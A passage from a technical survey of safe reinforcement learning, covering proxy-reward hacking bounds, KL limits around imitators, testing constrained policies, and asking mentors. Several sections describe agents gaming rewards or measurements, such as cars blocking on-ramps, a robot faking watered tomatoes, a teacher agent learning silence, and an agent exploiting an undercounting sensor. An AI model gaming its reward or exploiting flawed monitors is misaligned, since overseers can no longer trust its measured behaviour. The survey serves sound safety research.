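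Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that an inferred reward gives the right behaviour under all nearby transition probabilities and all constraint limits only if it equals the true reward up to an added constant. Demonstrations from one environment with several states can't determine the reward this precisely if the learner considers every possible reward function, but they can if the reward is a combination of a few features that shaping and constraint costs cannot reproduce. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can check whether the features meet this condition by computing the rank of a matrix.

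Learned constraints also depend on the system's dynamics, as the earlier braking example showed. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proposes, as future work, learning a separate constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. If a car with weak brakes must stay 20 metres from a wall and one with strong brakes 5 metres, the combined constraint forbids only the last 5 metres. This is closer to the real failure, hitting the wall, but it is too lax for the car with weak brakes unless its controller also plans ahead.

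An agent can also learn to respect an expert's constraints without inferring them. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) presents SCOPIL, an algorithm that maximises a known reward while requiring the agent to give enough probability to the expert's recorded actions. A multiplier adjusts the strength of this requirement during training.

SCOPIL was tested on a maze in which the agent tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole. The marble must stay above a line and outside a circle, but the agent sees only recordings of 40 games. The baselines were an ICRL algorithm and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that ignores the constraints.

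| Method | Violations per game | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPIL | 0.087 | −13.46 |
| ICRL | 1.54 | −11.88 |
| SAC | 1.99 | −11.31 |

These figures are averages over ten training runs with 40 test games each. Papadopoulos and Vouros think the ICRL agent failed because the expert sometimes passed the circle on the left and sometimes on the right, and the agent learned a path in between, which went through the circle. SCOPIL also needed an eighth as many training steps. But the test games began from the same positions as the demonstrations, so the results give little evidence about unfamiliar situations. With seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL's violations rose to 1.71 per game. SCOPIL also produces no explicit limit that a designer could inspect or move to another robot.

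### Improving on a trusted policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. They start instead from a "base policy", such as a model of ordinary human driving, and an imperfect reward, called a proxy. The agent tries to increase its proxy reward without straying far from the base policy.

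This starting point leads to a definition of reward hacking. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Reward hacking happens when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The definition therefore excludes policies trained on a reward unrelated to the goal, as well as policies that improve on the base policy by less than hoped.

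In a traffic simulation, for example, the true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But autonomous cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone pushed the true reward below the base policy's.

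Their main theorem limits how badly this can go:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward across the pairs it visits, and r is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's rescaled occupancy measure d is from the base policy's, d₀:

χ² = Σ d(s, a)² / d₀(s, a) − 1

One way to derive the bound is to split the proxy, in standard units, into r times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so a policy at divergence χ² can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

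Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.4. If χ² is 0.25, the remainder can account for at most 0.3 of the gain, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. If χ² is 1, the remainder could account for 0.6, and the true reward might fall by as much as 0.25. If the agent does anything that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no lower bound on the change in true reward.

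Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the proxy minus a multiple of √χ², with a heavier penalty when the correlation is weaker. The resulting policy avoids hacking if the lower bound is above zero, but a policy that meets this condition may not exist.

Developers of language models usually penalise differences between action choices instead, because these are easy to calculate. But small changes in action can add up. Suppose an agent can enter a room but never leave it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that enters with probability 0.1% at each step spends 9% of its discounted time there. If the probability rises to 1%, the agent's choices change on fewer than one step in a hundred, but its share of time in the room rises to 50%. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues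 prove that penalties on action choices alone can almost never guarantee a lower bound on the true reward. A single response from a language model has no later states, so in that case both kinds of penalty are the same.

They prefer chi-squared to KL divergence because it more heavily penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy. If a state-action pair takes up 0.01% of the base policy's time and 1% of the agent's, it adds about 0.05 to the KL divergence but about 1 to the chi-squared divergence.

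In a large environment, nobody can calculate the occupancy measures exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the base policy's, and lower the agent's reward for pairs that look unlike the base policy's. The other environments were a pandemic simulation, a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward, and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

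| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as on actions | 6.86 |
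| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tried | 8.54 |

The glucose results show the clearest benefit. Both action penalties left patients slightly worse off than the base policy did, while the chi-squared penalty on occupancy closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it closed only 11%, because the base policy was poor and the penalty kept the agent close to it.

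Two details weaken the comparison. First, each figure uses the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, which a designer with only a proxy couldn't identify. The occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights, however. Second, an occupancy penalty that compared only states, not actions, scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than either action penalty.

### When the trusted policy is a learned copy

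The trusted policy is often a person, and the agent can stay close only to a model trained to imitate that person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that limiting the KL divergence from such a model may fail to stop unwanted behaviour.

KL divergence depends on which policy comes first. Suppose a person never takes a certain harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because the recordings don't rule it out. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only about 0.01, so the imitator looks accurate. An agent that copies the imitator exactly will take the action 1% of the time. The divergence from the agent to the imitator is zero, which satisfies any limit on it, but the divergence from the agent to the person is infinite.

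Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is worst in new situations. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable explanation of the person's behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. The ordinary explanation is that the person will keep behaving as before. Another is that the person will do so only until some unprecedented event, and then pursue maximum reward. If the second explanation's program is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the ordinary explanation's weight. The recordings can't reduce this ratio, because both explanations predict the same behaviour until the event. After the event, the agent can pursue reward indefinitely with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 20 bits. More recordings help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

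The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for a whole conversation. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so with 20 nats the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing back. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once the conversation was silent, Mixtral also gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of the time. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

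Ten nats are enough to make behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 22,000 occur in every conversation. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent like this. The experiment shows that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that the imitator fails to rule out. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning high reward.

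A chi-squared limit would make that switch much harder, since the same change has a divergence of about 22,000. But it wouldn't prevent the harmful action that the imitator already takes 1% of the time, because an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it by any measure.

Cohen and colleagues instead propose a "pessimistic" imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give one action 90%, 80% and 95%, and the alternative 10%, 20% and 5%. The imitator takes the first action 80% of the time and the second 5%, and asks for help the remaining 15% of the time. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator, and an agent with a finite KL limit can never take it. As long as the set includes the correct model, which is highly probable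 under suitable settings, the agent is at least as close to the person as to the imitator.

Requests for help become rare over time, but people must be available to answer them. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues have not run experiments with it.

### What demonstrations leave out

Suppose a delivery robot learns from an expert who never used the back gate. A robot that matches features will avoid the gate if one of the features records gate use, and may use it freely otherwise. An ICRL algorithm will infer that the gate is forbidden if it would have been much quicker, but otherwise has no evidence either way. A chi-squared penalty rules the gate out, even if it is the best route. And if the robot ends up behind the gate by accident, the recordings don't show how to get back. Recording the same expert for longer won't help, though a mentor who answers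 questions during learning could.

Demonstrations also omit the expert's reasons. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) describes a ship's captain who values port A at 10, port B at 5 and port C at 1. The route to A runs beside dangerous waters, which carry a penalty of 100. The ship goes exactly where the captain steers, but the captain is overworked and likely to make mistakes, so the captain heads for B, where the route leaves more room for error.

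Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the captain's route is the best one for the captain's reward. The best route under the true reward leads to port A, which the captain avoids, so the learner rejects the true reward however many voyages it observes. Çelikok and colleagues keep the true reward as a candidate by modelling the captain's limitations as a penalty for departing from easy habits. Other rewards still fit the voyages, and the learner has to assume the right kind of limitation. The same voyages could also come from a captain whose employer had banned port A. An autopilot that steers perfectly should obey such a ban but need not copy a captain's caution.

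## Checking a policy trained under constraints

Even if a trained policy satisfies every constraint on average, a reviewer still needs to know what happens in individual episodes, whether the tests were long enough to reveal rare failures, and whether the program counted the right events.

### Good averages from bad policies

In the "different actions" task, Miura's limits of 2 and 8 uses of a2 rule out π11 and π22, which use it 0 and 10 times. But an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between π11 and π22 has an expected total of 5, which is within the limits, even though it uses the same action in both states in every episode.

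Neither tighter limits nor any other convex target set can exclude this lottery while allowing both good policies, π12 and π21. The lottery has the same occupancy measure as a fair lottery between those two policies, and a convex set that contains both policies' measures must also contain their average.

A single policy can have the same problem as a mixed policy if an early choice locks the agent in. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) describes an environment in which the first action leads permanently to one of two states. An agent that chooses at random divides its time evenly between them on average across runs, but in any one run it visits only one of them.

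A reviewer can often catch this by plotting the total for each episode. For the bad lottery, the plot has spikes at 0 and 10 and nothing near 5. Checking the requirement itself on each recorded episode is more reliable, which here means checking whether the agent ever used the same action in both states. If the returned policy is a mixture, the reviewer should also test each component policy separately. The designer can then repair the constraint by adding the previous action to the state and limiting repeats. The good policies never repeat an action, while the bad lottery has 9 expected discounted repeats.

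### Limits on single episodes

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that costs nothing in 90 episodes out of 100 and costs 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25. Here it is next to three other policies with the same average:

| Cost per episode | Average | Episodes over 25 | Average of the worst 10% |
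|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | None | 10 |
| 8 in 90% of episodes, 28 in the rest | 10 | 10% | 28 |
| 0 in 90% of episodes, 100 in the rest | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 0 in 99% of episodes, 1,000 in the rest | 10 | 1% | 100 |

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. A tail-risk constraint limits the average cost of the worst episodes, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The last policy would satisfy a chance constraint that lets 5% of episodes exceed 25, because the constraint doesn't limit how far they exceed it. Only the first policy would satisfy a limit of 25 on the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. Any policy that meets this tail limit exceeds 25 in at most 10% of episodes, so a tail limit also works as a cautious chance constraint.

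No limit on the occupancy measure can express a chance constraint exactly. The lottery between π11 and π22 has the same occupancy measure as the lottery between π12 and π21, but the first uses a2 more than 8 times in half of its episodes and the second never does. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) therefore adds the remaining cost budget to the state. Its method works backwards from the end of an episode to calculate the probability of exceeding the budget from each state and remaining budget. It rounds costs up and the budget down, and assumes the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data, so the calculated probability errs on the high side.

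The number of samples needed to certify safety grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is a safety margin below the allowed probability of overspending. Halving the margin therefore takes about four times as many samples. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better, but they assume that a solver can handle the resulting planning problem, and solving it may be very slow.

An ordinary limit on expected total cost can also enforce a chance constraint if the designer chooses the cost carefully. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for episodes of T + 1 steps by assigning a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one. If the expected undiscounted total cost is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of any unsafe step can't exceed this number, so it is also at most δ. With discounting, the designer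 has to tighten the limit slightly.

This limit is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose an agent spends 100 steps in lava in one episode out of 1,000. Its probability of failure is 0.1%, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, so it would break the limit for δ = 1%.

### Tail risk during training

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, train agents under a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. For a random cost Z, the average of the worst fraction β is

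CVaR = the minimum over t of t + (1/β) · E[max(Z − t, 0)]

where E is the expected value. For the policy that costs 100 in a tenth of episodes, with β = 0.2, the minimum is at t = 0 and equals 5 × 10 = 50. This is the average of the worst 20% of episodes, half of which cost 100 and half nothing. Other members of the family replace the max with a different function of Z − t. Once t is fixed, the expression is an ordinary expected cost, so a standard algorithm can train the policy while an outer loop adjusts t and the multipliers.

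However, Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to the costs of single steps, not to the totals of whole episodes. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, all with equal weight. One robot speeds on one step of every episode, and another speeds throughout one episode in a hundred. Both speed on 1% of steps, so a per-step measure has the same value for both. If the cost is always 0 or 1, the per-step CVaR is the event's rate divided by β, up to a maximum of 1, so limiting it is the same as setting a stricter ordinary limit.

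On four simulated navigation tasks, agents trained under constraints had no violations in the last ten episodes of each run. Ten episodes per run is too few to show that violations are rare. On one task, the constrained agent's average reward over those episodes was only 2.58, compared with 24.29 for an agent without constraints.

Limiting the tail of the cost over whole episodes may be much harder. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms that limit only the average cost on three navigation tasks with a budget of 25. In every combination they tried, the worst 10% of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget on average. Most of the agents also exceeded the limit on average cost, but even CPO agents that met it, with an average of 19, averaged 139 in their worst 10% of episodes. Four stronger kinds of constraint, including one that added the unspent budget to the state,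 reduced the reward to almost nothing without bringing the tail within budget.

On simulated running and walking tasks, several methods kept the tail of the cost distribution within the budget and still earned high rewards. Episodes that were both safe and rewarding were common in those tasks and rare in navigation. A reviewer can check how common they are by plotting reward against cost for each episode. If there are hardly any, a tighter limit may simply stop the agent from doing its task. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because all the successes were in running and walking tasks and all the failures were in navigation.

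### Requirements that depend on the number of runs

For nonlinear requirements, such as visiting places evenly or staying close to an expert, training usually applies the formula to the expected occupancy measure, which is an average over infinitely many episodes. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi et al., 2022) shows that the best policy by this standard can do badly over a few episodes.

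Take the earlier target of using both actions equally, which the lottery between π11 and π22 meets in expectation and π12 always misses slightly. This table shows the expected distance from the target after averaging the totals over a number of episodes:

| Episodes | Lottery between π11 and π22 | π12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
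| Infinitely many | 0 | 0.37 |

The lottery becomes the better choice only after about 230 episodes. Mutti and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss from optimising a policy for infinitely many episodes and then running it for only n. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it is largest for a robot whose designer cares about a single run.

In one single-episode test, an agent had six steps in which to visit three states equally often. The policy trained for infinitely many episodes chose at random in every state and sometimes visited them unevenly. The policy trained for one episode kept track of the states it had visited and visited them evenly every time. Keeping track scales poorly because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Three states and six steps already allow up to 729 sequences.

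Mutti and colleagues suggested that the gap would disappear in tasks that never end. Santos and colleagues show that it can remain, however long each run lasts, if later steps count for less. For strongly curved functions, they prove that the gap is at least a constant divided by the number of runs, and that the constant depends on how much the runs vary. With undiscounted long-run averages, the gap disappears if every policy settles into a single recurring set of states, but it can persist if different runs get stuck in different sets. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) presents a method for the single-run problem that plans each action while the agent is running, and proves that the method finds the best action given enough computation.

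Ordinary limits on expected totals don't have this mismatch, because the expected average is the same over ten episodes as over a million. But the average a reviewer observes still varies by chance.

### How many episodes to test

If an agent fails in a fraction p of episodes, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this probability drops below 5% at n = 299, so a reviewer who sees about 300 clean episodes can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean episodes is about 3/n. To verify that the delivery robot stays within a limit of one collision in a thousand trips, a reviewer needs to see about 3,000 clean trips.

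A few failures don't have to end the test, but they make it longer. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a reviewer needs:

| Failures seen | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The reviewer should choose a row before starting, because adding episodes after each failure until the result looks good gives a bad policy several chances to pass. Testing many saved versions of a policy and keeping one that passes has the same effect. If 20 versions each fail in 1% of episodes, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 299 episodes without a failure.

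A good policy can also fail the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 episodes without a failure. The designer should therefore aim for a failure rate well below the limit or plan a longer test.

The calculation assumes that the test episodes are independent and resemble the conditions in which the agent will work. Three hundred runs on the same map show little about other maps. Tetteh and Fleming generated a new layout for each of their 100 test episodes, but they switched off the agents' randomness. A reviewer should switch it off only if the deployed agent will also run without it, because some policies need randomness to meet their limits. For example, an agent that takes a2 40% of the time would never take it if it always chose the more likely action.

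Estimates of rare, expensive failures are especially unreliable. If one episode in ten costs 100 and the rest cost nothing, a test of ten episodes has a 35% chance of missing the problem completely. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that counting violations and averaging the worst cases both become unstable when violations are rare. It uses a bound that needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost:

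Pr(cost ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²)

With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, at most 10% of episodes can reach a cost of 25. The bound can be very loose. For the policy with a cost of 100 in a tenth of episodes, it gives 80% when the true figure is 10%. It also doesn't account for a disaster that never happened in the test, since the estimates of the mean and standard deviation leave it out too.

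### Safe at the end or safe throughout

If training takes place in the real world, a reviewer also has to ask when the agent met its limits. Researchers make several different claims about this:

| Claim | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The final policy meets the limit | Any amount of harm during training |
| The average over training meets the limit | Dangerous periods offset by cautious ones, as with oscillating multipliers |
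| Every policy used in training meets the limit in expectation | Individual episodes far over the limit |
| Every episode meets the limit | Harm that the measurements miss |

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the third meaning when it describes an algorithm as safe during learning. Its guarantee holds with high probability for all the policies at once, but only for their expected costs. If the limit is a 1% chance of collision and training takes 10,000 episodes, the agent could collide about 100 times without violating the guarantee.

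Li and colleagues' algorithm starts from a known safe policy and uses that policy's costs to determine how far it can explore, so a reviewer should check those costs first. If they are unknown, the algorithm can estimate them conservatively and still keep every policy within the limits. It can also limit the expected cost at a particular step instead of the total for the episode. Low costs at other steps then can't offset a high cost at that step, but low costs at the same step in other episodes still can.

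### When the program counts the wrong event

Every test so far relies on the program's record of what happened. Suppose the agent earns 1 each time it uses a2 and may use it at most 4 times, with discounting as before, but the sensor misses half of the uses in s1. Before training, a reviewer tests the sensor on an agent that always takes a2. The sensor records 7.63 of the 10 uses, so the reviewer concludes that it misses 24% of them and that a recorded total of 4 means a true total of about 5.2.

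Training makes this estimate wrong. The agent learns to take a2 every time it is in s1, where the sensor counts two uses as one. This adds 2.37 to the record, and the agent uses the remaining 1.63 in s0. The recorded total is exactly 4, but the true total is 6.37, so the sensor now misses 37% of uses. The reviewer should therefore recalibrate the sensor on the trained policy.

Karwowski and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the sides of the polytope. When training on a proxy reward brings the policy's occupancy measure to a side, the measure has to change direction and move along it, which may reduce the true reward. Each further turn brings the same risk. Their analysis covers rewards, but it also applies to measured limits, because while a multiplier is fixed, the agent maximises its reward minus the weighted recorded cost, which is a proxy for its reward minus the weighted true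 cost.

They also propose stopping training early. The designer supplies an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops when further changes to the policy no longer raise the proxy fast enough to guarantee that the true reward improves. In their experiments, this prevented every drop in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

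An agent can also stay within a cost limit by giving up on its task, even when the sensor works correctly. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, agents that had to push an object had an average cost of 8, within the budget of 25, but earned almost no reward. In another, a simulated four-legged agent trained with a self-adjusting multiplier passed even the tail test, with a cost of 6.1 in its worst episodes, but its reward was −628. Agents trained with a fixed multiplier averaged a reward of 2,656 on the same task. The −628 result came from a single run, so it doesn't show that self-adjusting multipliers are worse, but it shows why a reviewer can't judge a policy by its costs alone.

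To find faults in the measurements, a reviewer needs a second way to detect the constrained event, such as having people watch recordings. Episodes with unusually high reward and no recorded violations are a good place to look for exploits. Estimating the true failure rate requires a separate random sample, because episodes chosen for being suspicious are not typical.

### Checklist for reviewers

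1. Test the exact policy that will be deployed, including any randomness and every component of a mixture.
2. Check the original requirement on each episode. Two clusters of totals on either side of an acceptable average suggest a lottery between bad behaviours.
3. Report the share of episodes over the limit and the average of the worst 10%, as well as the overall average.
4. For a curved requirement, calculate the result over as many episodes as the agent will actually run.
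5. Choose the policy and the number of test episodes before testing. Allow at least 3/p clean episodes for a failure limit of p.
6. If training happens in the real world, ask for the record of violations during training as well as the final result.
7. Compare the recorded events with an independent check after training. A rise in the share of missed events suggests that the agent is exploiting the sensor.
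8. Look at the reward alongside the costs. Low costs with almost no reward usually mean that the agent has stopped doing its task.

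## Asking a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

A record of violations during training shows a reviewer harm that has already happened. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, the agent has to learn to avoid it without ever making it.

Kosoy's earlier example, in which the safe action and the trap swap places, is a version of what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) calculates the regret when one action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 at every step, and the other to "hell", where it is always 0, and the agent can never leave either. If the agent doesn't know which action is which and both possibilities are equally likely, it ends up in hell half the time however it chooses, so its expected regret over T steps is at least T/2.

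Most learning theory assumes that mistakes can be undone, either because the agent can get from any state to any other or because the environment resets from time to time. Algorithms built on these assumptions keep trying every action, and Kosoy points out that they therefore fall into every trap they encounter. Some researchers instead give the agent prior knowledge, such as a complete list of the actions that cause a catastrophe.

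One query to a mentor solves the problem only if the mentor's choice is evidence of what is safe. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. Both assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, so neither model covers a mentor who gets tired or changes their mind.

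### Delegating until an action is safe under every hypothesis

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the environment behaves and how the advisor, or mentor, chooses actions. The agent knows from the start how the reward depends on the state.

Under every hypothesis, the advisor has to be "sane", which means two things:

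- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still attainable.
- In every state, the advisor takes some long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes an earlier version in which only the advisor saw the reward. That version needed a much better advisor, whose most likely choice was always the best action.

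The agent works in intervals of fixed length. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for that hypothesis. At each step it then does the following:

1. Look up the action that the plan recommends.
2. Check whether the advisor would sometimes take this action under every remaining hypothesis.
3. If so, take the action. If not, delegate the step to the advisor.
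4. Update the probability of each hypothesis using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
5. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The check in step 2 works because a sane advisor never enters a trap, so if the advisor would sometimes take an action under a given hypothesis, that action is safe under that hypothesis. An action that passes the check for every remaining hypothesis is therefore safe whichever of them is true.

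The agent considers two hypotheses in Heaven or Hell. Suppose it draws the one in which a1 leads to heaven. The advisor would never take a1 if the other hypothesis were true, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor takes a1, which rules out the other hypothesis, so the agent never needs to ask again.

The agent can also do better than its advisor. Suppose one safe action earns 0.5 and another earns 1, but the advisor takes the better one only 10% of the time and so earns 0.55 on average. Once the agent has seen the advisor take the better action, it knows the action is safe. It also knows the reward function, so it can take that action every time.

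The agent discards unlikely hypotheses because a single far-fetched one in which an action is deadly could otherwise keep it delegating for a very long time. The risk is that it discards the true hypothesis, after which nothing stops it from entering a trap. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), averaged over the hypotheses. The expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε), because the agent starts with ln N of uncertainty and each delegation removes, on average, at least an amount proportional to ηε.

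With ten hypotheses and ε = 0.1, a threshold of 0.01 allows about 2,300 delegations, ignoring constants, and up to a 9% chance of discarding the true hypothesis. A threshold of 0.001 reduces that maximum chance to 0.9% but allows about 23,000 delegations.

Kosoy sets the threshold according to how far ahead the agent plans, measured by the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). The bound on total regret then grows as the 3/4 power of the horizon, and the bound on the number of delegations as the 1/4 power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound becomes 1,000 times larger and the delegation bound 10 times larger, so the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth of its previous value.

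The constants are large, even though the rates look good. The bound on regret grows faster than N^1.5. Even with ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and the proof's unspecified constant set to 1, it is uninformative until the effective horizon passes about 28 million steps. The algorithm also has to update the probability of every hypothesis at every step, which is impractical if the hypotheses have to cover everything that might happen on a road. Other Bayesian agents defer to mentors in more general environments, but they face the same difficulty.

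### Surviving every step

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a list of hypotheses. They also set reward aside at first and ask only how an agent can avoid catastrophe, meaning any harm that cannot be repaired.

At each step t the agent observes a state and then either chooses an action or queries the mentor. Its choice has a survival probability μₜ, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product

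μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

Small risks matter much more when we multiply the chances of surviving each step than when we average them. An agent with a 0.1% risk at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Ordinary no-regret learning therefore isn't good enough. For example, it can allow an extra risk per step of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. This shrinks towards zero as T grows, but over 10,000 steps it is still 1% per step, and the agent has practically no chance of surviving them all.

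Plaut and colleagues define regret as the logarithm of the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the logarithm of the agent's, and they require total regret to shrink towards zero as the planned length of the run grows. An agent meant to run for a million steps must add less risk in total than one meant to run for a thousand, so the designer must make it more careful from the start.

Matching the mentor is worth little if the mentor would almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

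### Local generalisation

The agent will rarely see exactly the same state twice, so it relies on the mentor's answers staying useful in similar states, as mentioned earlier. The exact assumption is called local generalisation. Let m(s) be the mentor's action in state s. Then for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · (distance between s and s′)

The left side is the difference in safety, in state s, between the mentor's action for s and the mentor's action for s′. The constant L limits how quickly this difference can grow with distance.

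For example, suppose a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can safely be ignored. If L is 0.05 per millimetre, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot that is otherwise the same adds at most half a percentage point of risk. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails for this measure of distance, and the designer would need one that treats the two spots as far apart.

The agent has to calculate how far its current state is from the nearest relevant state in which it asked the mentor, but it doesn't need to know L or have an explicit map of the states. This is still a demanding requirement, because it amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

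### Why similarity is not enough

Local generalisation alone isn't enough to make the agent independent of its mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

In the proof, the states are the points between 0 and 1, divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe everywhere, and the other is slightly risky in the middle but safe at the edges. The action that is safe everywhere varies independently from section to section, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others.

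Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1. The risky action then has at most a 0.00005 probability of causing a catastrophe, and 0.000025 on average. If the agent makes 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections have no answer, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions and has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

The mentor's policy must follow a pattern that the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple in one of two senses. The class may have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that the worst possible sequence of states can force on the best learner when it is told the right answer after every step. Or the class may have a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a limit to how many states it can label in every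 possible way. In the second case, the states must also be somewhat random, so that no adversary can pick each one exactly.

An agent might have to learn the rule "brake if the car ahead is closer than d metres", where d is unknown. The class of such rules has VC dimension 1. It can't label two distances in every possible way, because any rule that brakes at 20 metres also brakes at 10. An adversary can still force endless mistakes by always choosing a distance between the longest one known to require braking and the shortest one known not to, but some randomness in the distances prevents this.

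### Three reductions

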